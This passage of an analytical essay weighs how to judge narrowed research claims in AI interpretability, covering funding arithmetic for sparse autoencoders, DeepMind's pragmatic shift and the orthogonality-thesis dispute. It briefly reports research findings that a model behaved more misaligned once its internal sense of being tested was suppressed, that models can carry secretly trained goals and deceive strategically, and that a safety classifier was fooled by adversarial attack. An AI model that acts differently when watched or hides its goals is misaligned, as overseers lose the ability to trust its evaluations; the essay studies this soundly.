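The numbers in the following example are invented. Before a refutation, a method has a 10% chance of a transformative result worth 100 and a 40% chance of becoming a handy tool worth 10. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Leaving alternatives aside for the moment, its expected value is

$$0.10\times100+0.40\times10=14$$

The refutation cuts the chance of the transformative result to 1% and leaves the handy tool slightly more likely than before, at 50%:

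$$0.01\times100+0.50\times10=6$$

Now suppose a cheaper method already delivers 8 of the tool's 10 units of value but contributes nothing towards the transformative result. The tool then adds only 2, and the totals before and after the refutation become

$$0.10\times100+0.40\times2=10.8$$

$$0.01\times100+0.50\times2=2$$

The cheaper method was always available, but accounting for it reduced the total by less than a quarter before the refutation and reduces it by two-thirds now. Researchers can be a little careless about baselines when they hope for a large benefit, but once that hope fades, how much is left depends mostly on the baselines.

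To judge whether 2 is enough, the funder has to compare it with other uses for the same money. If the budget would add 5 elsewhere, paying for the method was right before the refutation and would be wrong after it, even if everybody involved was honest throughout. But the totals depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 2 |
| The chance of the transformative result falls only to 5% | 10.8 | 6 |
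| The transformative result is worth 1,000 | 100.8 | 11 |
| The cheaper method gives 3 of the 10 | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| The cheaper method gives all 10 | 10 | 1 |

With 5 as the figure to beat, the decision changes once the remaining chance of a transformative result passes 4%. No experiment on today's models can distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% chance, so two careful people can agree about every result and still disagree about the grant. Assigning a larger value to a transformative result can also justify almost any programme, as in the row with the value of 1,000. But if that result is advanced AI turning out to be safe, rival methods are pursuing it too, and the funder should also multiply their chances by 1,000.

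A small grant can make sense when a large one doesn't. Suppose a pilot costing a tenth of the full budget would reveal for certain whether the transformative result is possible. There is a 1% chance that it is, in which case the full programme would produce 100, compared with 5 if the same budget were spent elsewhere. The pilot is therefore worth 0.01 × 95, or 0.95, which is more than the 0.5 its funding would have added elsewhere. Real pilots are much less conclusive, which lowers the figure.

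These calculations also treat the method as a single project. Funders more often have to decide whether to add an eleventh team to the ten already working on it, and the eleventh will usually add less than the average team because the others have taken the best ideas.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues applied similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though without numbers. They wrote that the large investment in SAEs had been "most justified" by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability. As this now seemed less likely, they speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". They still called future SAE work valuable, which is consistent with thinking the field had put too much into it.

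Smith and colleagues also wanted a different kind of SAE work. Researchers had spent much of their effort on getting SAEs to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer active features. The team wanted them to find out why SAEs fail at practical tasks, and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. Someone who hopes to find a model's true concepts needs a very accurate SAE, but a much cheaper, less accurate one may be enough for someone who only wants suggestions to follow up. Narrowing the claim therefore changes which work is worth funding as well as how much to spend on it.

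*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by the DeepMind team in December 2025, explains that the team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 because they might have provided a readable version of any activation, which would have made many other problems far easier. The team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in how it measured progress. It spent six months improving a reconstruction score while nobody knew what a better but still imperfect score meant, so it learned little about whether its hope was realistic. It learned far more once it tried SAEs on practical tasks. By this account, pursuing SAEs was defensible, but the team could have tested them sooner and more cheaply.

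One commenter, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, disagreed about the bet and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The early scepticism deserves credit, but failure doesn't show that the bet was bad. A method with a 10% chance of transforming the field will fail to do so nine times out of ten. To show that the money was wasted, a sceptic would have to argue that the chance was far lower or that something better went unfunded.

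The team now starts a project with a "North Star", its term for a goal that matters for future AI. It then picks a "proxy task" that it can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with a task.

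Its prime example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the model's internal signal that it was being tested, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The edit could itself have caused some of that behaviour, so the 8% is not an exact measure of what the tests had missed. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple subtraction, although the DeepMind researchers would have expected them to help.

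Proxy tasks have their own risks. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

The team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but it argues that the *next* researcher would do more good on practical tasks, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value warrants. Yet the team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, which is a significant gap in an argument about where the next researcher should go.

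The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, arrives within two to five years. A funder who expects AGI much later could accept all of the team's evidence and still spend the money differently.

### Is approximate interpretability enough?

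If someone never expected a transformative result, the refutation takes away little of the research's expected value. Marks took this position in his reply to the March post, where he doubted that an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model would be worth much more than a vague one. On this view, nearly all the value in the worked example came from the handy tool from the start.

This makes the case for SAEs easier to refute. Marks concluded that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague interpretability "should already be useful". Someone who holds this view can't answer today's failures by predicting a breakthrough in ten years.

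Nanda's team mostly valued SAEs for finding problems nobody had anticipated, which Marks thought might account for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Marks expected more from cases where people know what is wrong with a model's reasoning but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies may rely on gender. Marks and colleagues had shown that a person could inspect the classifier's SAE features and switch off those related to gender, without any data labelled for gender.

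A simpler method then did well on the same task by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks conceded that this made the task look easier than expected and weakened the evidence that the SAE method would work on harder ones. Another commenter doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could collect better data instead. Marks's argument still holds where such data can't exist, as in one of Marks's examples, distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks people believe. But a funder would want to see SAEs succeed in a case like that, with no easy shortcut, before paying much for the research.

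### Research without a known use

Some researchers object to listing outcomes in advance. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that for the most important breakthroughs "it's nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" beforehand. A theory of change is an account of how the work will lead to the benefit. Newton and Darwin could hardly have supplied one for mechanics or evolution before they had the theories.

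Rohin Shah of DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had produced much of the AI progress that now worries people, so its results can also have negative value.

David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability group, uses the history of Murano glass to argue for curiosity (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). He recalls that Murano's glassmakers were doing well selling spectacles in 1600. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into a telescope and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no commercial purpose, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

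A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and edited the post. Galileo also had good reason to trust his telescope, since anyone who doubted what it showed of a distant ship could check when the ship reached port. The nearest equivalent test for SAEs is the artificial data with known features, and most SAE designs missed the great majority of those features.

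In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, lists other fields that people once dismissed as irrelevant. They include number theory before modern encryption and neural networks until quite recently. The list would be stronger evidence if it also included fields that stayed obscure. Potts acknowledged in August 2025 that interpretability still had no real success story in safety.

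DeepMind's researchers largely agree that undirected work may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though they disagree about how much. But this is an argument for funding curiosity-driven research on any open question about neural networks. It gives no special reason to fund SAEs, whose prospects have fallen since 2024 while those of untested ideas haven't.

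Leo Gao of OpenAI published the most direct reply to DeepMind four days later, in *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025). Gao concedes that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but defends the goal because research is about "big bets with big payoffs". Gao has moved from SAEs to training new models whose connections are mostly zero, so that people can trace which parts do what. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect, as Gao notes, because the new models were built to be easy to read. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* also calls this work "a very ambitious bet".

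A commenter asked what "full" understanding could mean, since no person can hold all of a model's detail in mind. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, it is unclear why anyone should call it ambitious instead of pragmatic. Using the ambitious goal to justify funding while defending only the modest one is a motte-and-bailey. The benefits of full understanding should count in favor of funding only if the researchers are still trying to achieve it.

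Gao's better argument is that people can often learn a lot about today's models by questioning them or reading their reasoning, but many such methods will probably stop working at some point. Gao hopes that real understanding will last longer. Potts similarly thinks that anyone responsible for a model's risks should rely on behavioural tests for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests fail. If they are right, a simpler method that gives 8 of the 10 today may give only 3 on the models that matter. Anthropic's interpretability team has since mentioned the growth of unwritten reasoning among its reasons for changing priorities, so the worry is not just theoretical. This strengthens the case for looking inside models in general, but that includes using linear probes.

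### When baselines choose the research

Comparing every technique with the simplest alternative may also end funding for the work that teaches people most. Studying a model's internals costs more than questioning it. If both approaches catch the same number of lies, a funder will drop the expensive one, even if only the expensive one has revealed how the model produces a lie. Over several rounds of funding, researchers will learn to choose projects that do well in the comparison.

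The DeepMind team answers that tasks can measure understanding. In the hidden-goal experiment, for example, researchers had to work out what goal Anthropic had secretly trained into a model. A researcher can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from behaving deceptively, then try it. Such tasks answer much of the objection, although they don't measure understanding that doesn't yet lead to a prediction. The team also reports that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, whose exploratory work it admires, uses tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them too early.

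Gao would measure understanding directly. Researchers would write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to simulate that activity, and put the simulated values into the model. If the explanation is right and complete, the model should perform as well as before. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the toughest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Gao thinks such revision is normal for a healthy field.

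The two sides therefore disagree about what an intermediate score is worth. Gao sees a better score on an imperfect measure as progress towards the goal. The DeepMind team spent half of 2024 improving such a score but couldn't say what it had gained. A funder can reasonably support some research of Gao's kind, but should ask beforehand what score would count as disappointing.

### People, grants and company funding

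Nobody publishes a budget for SAEs, so the number of people working on them is the best available guide. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents. The organisations it classifies under interpretability account for 122, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire. But it assigns each organisation to a single category, so it counts all of Anthropic's 40 as interpretability researchers and none of DeepMind's 30, although those 30 include Nanda's team. McAleese describes the final figures as intuitive guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

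*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) counts by line of research instead. Its reviewers say they spent only about two hours on each entry. The Shallow Review table has fourteen groups that work with model internals, including these six:

| Line of research | Full-time equivalents | Papers listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (mainly SAEs) | 50–100 | 44 |
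| Monitoring concepts | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Model diffing | 10–30 | 9 |

Adding up all fourteen categories gives between about 380 and 930 people, several times McAleese's 122. Some researchers appear in several categories, so the sum is too high by an unknown amount. By these rough figures, about three times as many people worked on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability in 2025.

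The sparse coding row comes closest to the wide claim. In Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, the stated aim is "a principled decomposition" of activations into "atomic components", which people could then use to identify deception. This is close to the early hope for a crisp and complete list of concepts. But the papers listed there include the study by Kantamneni and colleagues that found no consistent advantage for SAEs, and Nanda co-wrote about a dozen of them. So 50 to 100 is an estimate of how many people worked on SAEs for any reason, including to find their faults. If each cost $300,000 a year, which is only a guess, the total would be $15 million to $30 million a year. Salaries and computing at the largest companies could push it well above that.

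Company funding is larger and harder to connect to SAEs. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the money is for tools to design and monitor models, scientific discovery, and basic research. The company cites a language model that hallucinates half as often and a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, but doesn't mention SAEs by name. Its investors could profit even if nobody ever lists all of a model's concepts.

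Philanthropic totals are no easier to divide. The Shallow Review lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the funders of sparse coding. Ohio State's *Event Recap* puts Coefficient Giving's grants at more than $4 billion since 2014, but that figure covers all the causes it funds.

These figures can't show whether 50 to 100 people was too many, because that depends on the odds of a transformative result, but they do suggest where the next grant should go. The best remaining argument for SAEs is their use in discovery, and in the best comparison so far a language-model method did about as well. SAEs therefore add little unless they turn out to be much cheaper or to find things that other methods miss. On present evidence, large grants for better general-purpose SAEs are hard to justify, while small grants to make SAEs cheaper or to compare them directly with other discovery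 methods are easier to defend.

In 2026, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences applied a similar test in a call for interpretability research on deceptive AI. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, as a pilot that might lead to a significantly larger investment. It wanted methods that outperform baselines that lack access to a model's weights, and ruled out work on SAE training objectives that doesn't evaluate the effect on monitoring or steering. It also welcomed negative results showing that ordinary finetuning consistently beats interpretability-based methods.

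This standard is sensible for interpretability as a whole, but it is too easy for SAEs in one way. Linear probes need access to the model's internals and so aren't required baselines, which means an SAE method could qualify by beating prompting even if it lost to a probe. The standard is also too hard in another way, because deception is a concept chosen in advance, and general-purpose auditing is out of scope unless it explicitly addresses deceptive behaviour. A funder who wanted to test the narrowed claim would pay for a contest in finding unexpected problems, with a good language-model method as the baseline and the costs of both methods included in the score.

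## Weighing the tests and avoiding false accusations

A critic who applies all the tests may get conflicting results. A team may have left a caveat in a footnote and later corrected itself openly, or it may have made an excellent, testable new claim while denying that anything had changed. Counting passes and failures doesn't help, because the tests measure different things.

The best evidence about honesty is whether the team published the narrow claim before the refutation and whether it made the wide claim again afterwards. A mismatch between a paper's abstract and its body is weaker evidence, since people also oversell their work out of enthusiasm. If nobody can test the narrow claim, that is mostly a problem with the claim rather than a sign of dishonesty, unless the team keeps refusing to name a result that would count against it. Whether the method still deserves funding has no bearing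 on honesty.

A critic can combine the tests in this order:

1. Check that the negative result refuted something this speaker had claimed. If it didn't, the speaker has narrowed nothing.
2. Ask whether a fair reader of the original text would already have understood the narrow claim. If so, this is an honest clarification.
3. If not, look for a statement by the authors that their earlier claim was too strong. With such a statement, it is an acknowledged correction. Without one, it is an unacknowledged narrowing.
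4. Look for the wide claim in what the same speaker says to other audiences and later on. If the speaker still makes it without new evidence, this is a motte-and-bailey retreat, whatever the earlier steps suggested.

The last step can overturn a favorable result. If the lie detector's team admits in March that it claimed too much, then sells the detector as a general one in September, the admission shows only that the team knew the general claim was too strong. This step also continues indefinitely, so any milder label is provisional.

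### A worked example

It is often unclear whether a team has repeated its wide claim. An old sentence may remain on an unmaintained web page, or a critic may have mistaken an aim for a result. In such cases it helps to estimate how likely a retreat is. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 100 teams have each defended a narrow claim after a failed test, and 20 of them are retreating. The narrow claim is missing from the original text for 70% of the retreating teams and 30% of the others, which is 14 retreating teams and 24 others. A critic who knows only that the claim is missing should therefore raise the chance of a retreat from 20% to 14 in 38, or about 37%.

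The critic then finds what looks like the wide claim in a later text. Suppose this happens with 60% of retreating teams and, because of neglected web pages and similar accidents, with 10% of the others. Of the 14 and the 24, that leaves 8.4 and 2.4, so the chance of a retreat rises to about 78%. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{0.70}{0.30}\times\frac{0.60}{0.10}=3.5,\qquad \frac{3.5}{1+3.5}\approx 0.78$$

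The missing claim multiplies the odds of a retreat by only 2.3, while the apparent repetition multiplies them by 6. A critic who has found only that the narrow claim is new should therefore still think a retreat is less likely than not.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signs are independent within each group of teams, and they may not be. A team that writes carelessly is likely both to leave limits out of its paper and to leave old claims on its website, even if it has no plan to return to those claims. If 30% of the innocent teams with a missing claim also seem to repeat the wide one, the second ratio falls from 6 to 2. Critics can also count one sign twice, such as by listing a press release and a news story that copied it as separate repetitions.

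| Assumption changed | Chance of a retreat |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| The critic looks for a repetition and finds none | 21% |
| Careless but innocent teams repeat the claim 30% of the time | 54% |
| The starting chance is 5% | 42% |
| The starting chance is 50% | 93% |

The result depends heavily on the starting chance, and people who already distrust a laboratory will set it high. Nobody seems to have measured any of these rates for alignment research, so the result isn't precise enough to publish as a finding. The calculation is more useful for showing two people who disagree about a team where their assumptions differ.

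### When different people make the two claims

The main objection to motte-and-bailey charges is that different people made the wide and narrow claims. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives a hypothetical example of three groups that share a label. Group A always makes a sensible claim, group B always makes a crazy one, and group C makes the crazy claim but defends the sensible one when challenged. A member of group A truthfully says that the group never believed the crazy claim and produces texts to prove it. The accuser replies that those texts are just the motte and points to real examples from group C. No evidence from group A could now change the accuser's mind, so the charge is as unfalsifiable as the doctrine it attacks.

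Shackel partly accepted this objection in 2014. He agreed that statements by different people don't add up to a fallacy, but held that critics can fairly apply the charge to people who say they follow the same doctrine. Some of them can advance the bold claims while others protect those claims by defending the modest ones.

This reply works best where people have something definite to adhere to, such as a party programme or a joint statement. The youth organisations of Finnish political parties, for example, often make more radical claims than their parent parties. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggests that this is partly deliberate and partly because the members are young, and that the parties benefit because nobody can tell how much of it is deliberate.

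Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't belong to a shared programme, and using SAEs doesn't commit them to everything other users have hoped for the technique. Some people who train SAEs hope to list every concept in a model, others want to search through headlines, and several have published the best evidence against the technique.

Peng and colleagues' defense of SAEs is a good test of Shackel's reply. The five researchers, who work at Cornell and Berkeley, did not make the original claims for SAEs. They attribute the early excitement mainly to researchers who study models' inner mechanisms. When they defend SAEs as a tool for discovery, they aren't retreating from a bolder position of their own.

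They are still responsible for what they did write. In June 2025, after the main negative results, they wrote in their introduction to the technique that SAEs produce neurons that "can be explained by a single concept". This is close to the early hope of crispness, although they cite other people's work for the claim and acknowledge elsewhere that a feature may miss some texts that contain its concept. A critic can fairly ask them to reconcile the two statements, but not to defend the hope that SAEs would list everything a model knows.

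People who make only modest claims may still have a duty to readers whom their colleagues have misled. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* expects a sensible member of a group to admit, when challenged, that other members are saying crazy things. Another would ask whether the person is willing to post on the group's channel that the crazy claim is false. It is somewhat suspicious when someone benefits from a claim that they disown only in private. Sam Marks's concession about other people's hopes for SAEs meets the standard because he made it publicly.

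A bold claim can also spread when the author made only a cautious one. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes an account of "hedge drift", in which an author publishes a claim with caveats and other people drop the caveats when they repeat it. Some authors may welcome this, since they get the publicity and can still point to the caveats. Others merely fail to prevent it, which is a smaller fault, but still a fault if one sentence in the abstract would have prevented it.

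Some motte-and-bailey retreats are deliberate. A commenter on the same post wrote that "some mild motte-and-bailey" was not obviously a bad idea if it helped build a broad coalition against the risk of human extinction. The comment was about public campaigning, and it would be a mistake to assume that researchers treat their results the same way.

### The dispute over the orthogonality thesis

An older argument in AI safety shows how hard it can be to settle a motte-and-bailey charge even when all the texts are available. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle" go with more or less any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He named this claim the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine far cleverer than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand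 on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post from 2022, makes the fullest case that this is a motte-and-bailey. It distinguishes three claims:

- Almost any goal could go with high intelligence, so AI won't necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so friendly AI is extremely unlikely.

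According to the post, the published arguments support only the possibility, but people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time, cite them as if they supported the other two claims. This might lead the movement to prioritize AI too much.

The gap in the logic is real. "Some possible agent is both brilliant and hostile" is a statement about what could exist. Anyone deciding how much to spend on AI safety also needs an estimate of

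$$\Pr(\text{hostile}\mid\text{people build it})$$

and the possibility alone is compatible with a probability close to 0 or close to 1. A commenter borrowed an illustration from the researcher Ben Garfinkel: people could in principle give cars any goals, which says next to nothing about the goals cars will have.

The evidence that people confuse the claims is thinner. In one small poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone objected that "no relationship" might mean only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have steered them. The author's best guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis held the strong reading, which is too wide a range to show how common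 that reading was. But one reader volunteered that, before reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers were worried.

The usual reply is that the supposed motte is the thesis itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, describes it as a statement about which designs are possible, not which ones a researcher would want to build. Its "strong form" adds only that an agent with a strange goal need not be especially complicated or twisted. On this view, the thesis is meant to answer people who assume that a sufficiently clever AI will automatically be kind. The case for worrying about AI also needs other premises, such as Bostrom's argument that agents with very different final goals would mostly have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources.

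Bostrom passes the tests on the main point. His original statement of the thesis includes the words "in principle", and a footnote explains that the thesis concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to give a machine in practice. To argue from possibility to danger, he adds a separate premise, that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That premise may be wrong, but critics can attack it directly. If Bostrom answered the charge by saying that the thesis was only ever about possibility, that would be an honest clarification.

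His wording still gave readers some excuse. The abstract omits "in principle", although it mentions caveats and refers to "possible" minds. Later in the paper he writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals", which sounds like the strongest of the three claims. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares this text with a newer one, where Bostrom describes the exceptions more carefully but tells readers not to let them obscure the "basic point" about independence.

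Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes a similar shift. Armstrong asks whether high intelligence would "go along with certain motivations and goals", which is a question about correlation, and two sentences later introduces a thesis about possibility. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* blames the language and the name, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". It doesn't accuse either philosopher of intending to mislead.

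The critics also made mistakes. Under the same post, a commenter quoted four points that Eliezer Yudkowsky had made to the economist Bryan Caplan and objected that they didn't show alignment to be difficult. Another reader pointed out Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the commenter hadn't seen. It began "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve".

The dispute was still going in April 2026, when *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* specified which claim it disputed in order to avoid the confusion. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality and that strange minds are possible. It rejects only the expectation that a mind which keeps improving itself will stay bound to a crude goal left over from training. A reader still complained that the essay described this outcome in one place as something that "should be expected" and in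 another as something that "can" happen.

Critics can drift between a strong and a weak version of a claim just as defenders do. Randy Harris made this point against Shackel in a commentary quoted in the forum discussion *The motte and bailey fallacy*. Harris wrote that an accuser may also avoid real debate by "retreating to his siege engine".

On this evidence, the name of the thesis is misleading, and some readers have concluded that something is probable only because it is possible. The evidence does not show Bostrom making that argument himself and then denying it under criticism.

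### What each mistake costs

A false accusation punishes researchers for clarifying their claims. Redwood's team volunteered that its tone had been too positive, and a hostile reader could have quoted the admission as proof of bad faith. If people treat corrections this way, other teams will learn to keep quiet about the limits of their work or keep defending claims they no longer believe.

When critics miss a retreat, people keep believing a claim that has failed. Funders keep paying for research based on it, and students choose careers in that research. In alignment, a company might also release a model because it trusts a safety method that doesn't work.

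Suppose a false charge does harm $F$ and a missed retreat does harm $M$. If those were the only things at stake, a critic should make the charge only when the probability $p$ of a retreat satisfies

$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If the two harms are equal, a probability above 50% is enough to justify an accusation. If a false charge is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, and the 78% in the example falls just short. A critic can also publish the old and new claims side by side without making an accusation. This warns funders almost as well and does the authors little harm if they have a good explanation.

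### Wording the charge

A critic does best to describe how a claim changed before suggesting a motive. A critic of the lie detector could write: "In May the team wrote that the detector catches lies. In November it wrote that the detector is for trivia questions. We found no earlier text with that limit." Anyone can check these sentences, and they are true whatever the team intended. Calling the change a motte-and-bailey retreat also requires evidence that the team repeated the wide claim, and calling it dishonest requires evidence of what the team was thinking.

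That last kind of evidence is rare, and people often narrow their claims for innocent reasons. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admitted to switching between a strong and a weak claim by accident "far more often than is comfortable", and found the switch hard to notice. Showing such a person quotations of both claims will probably help more than naming a fallacy. Others fall back on the narrow claim because a colleague understands the arguments for the wide one better than they do.

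Before publishing, the critic should ask the authors whether they still hold the wide claim, where they first wrote the narrow one, and whether they would put the narrow one on their funding page. If they admit that they claimed too much and are willing to say so in public, the case is an acknowledged correction. If they point to an old text that the critic had missed, it may be an honest clarification. No reply means little, since busy people ignore strangers' emails. For cases where the two sides still can't agree who changed position, Alexander advised on Slate Star Codex that they drop the motte-and-bailey label and return to the question in dispute, because the discussion must have gone wrong several steps earlier.

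Authors can make narrowed claims easier to judge. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* recommends that people who ask others to agree to a simple statement also state the larger position they hold. A research team could do this in two sentences: "We now claim only that the detector works on trivia. We still hope to catch every lie, but we have not shown that we can."

### The three cases compared

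The table applies the tests to contrast-consistent search (CCS), SAEs and Redwood's injury classifier. Confidence is "high" where texts with known dates or experiments largely settle the entry, "medium" where the evidence supports the entry but has gaps, and "low" where the entry depends mostly on judgement.

| Test | CCS | SAEs | Redwood's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the negative result refute? | The idea that consistency singles out truth, by a proof and experiments. The accuracy figures stand. (High) | Completeness for the SAEs tested, and usefulness on the tasks tested, but not discovery. The main studies mostly used one family of SAEs. (Medium) | The hope of a filter that never fails. People could still fool it in 26 minutes with a tool. (High) |
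| Was the narrow claim already in print? | Partly. Burns's 2022 post warned about human opinions, but not about irrelevant features such as "Banana". (High) | Yes. Anthropic admitted in May 2024 that its features were incomplete, and a discovery method appeared the month before DeepMind's results. (High) | Partly. The first abstract limited the claim to attacks used in training but left out the size of the gain. (High) |
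| Do the front and the body agree? | Not fully. A footnote weakens the abstract's claim about misleading prompts. (High) | Not fully. The opening summary of Anthropic's 2024 paper left out the missing features and the lack of a way to score them. (High) | Each sentence was accurate, but together they suggested too much. The conference abstract gives the size. (High) |
| Can the narrow claim be tested? | Yes. If truth-like features are few, the many accurate probes should agree on new questions. (Medium) | Yes. In the best contest at finding unknown differences between models, a language-model method did about as well. (Medium) | Yes, by running adversarial training again with better attacks and more frequent updates. (Medium) |
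| Did the same speaker repeat the wide claim? | No sign of it. Burns co-wrote a 2025 paper that says CCS often can't find knowledge. (Medium) | No clear case. Amodei's 2025 essay states an aim, and he had narrowed nothing beforehand. (Medium) | No sign of it in the interview, the follow-up or the conference version. (Medium) |
| Does it deserve more money? | Little for CCS itself. There is a better case for newer ways of finding knowledge without labels, though they also fail on realistic data. (Medium) | Small grants for direct comparisons are easy to defend, and large general ones are not. This depends on the odds of a breakthrough. (Low) | The experiment can't settle it, because its flaws weaken the evidence in both directions. (Low) |
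| Outcome | Honest clarification about human opinions, for readers of the post. On truth itself, something close to an acknowledged correction, late and in an appendix. (Medium) | It varies by speaker. DeepMind's team made an acknowledged correction (high). Marks probably made an honest clarification (medium). Peng and colleagues had no wide claim of their own to narrow (high). | Acknowledged correction. (High) |
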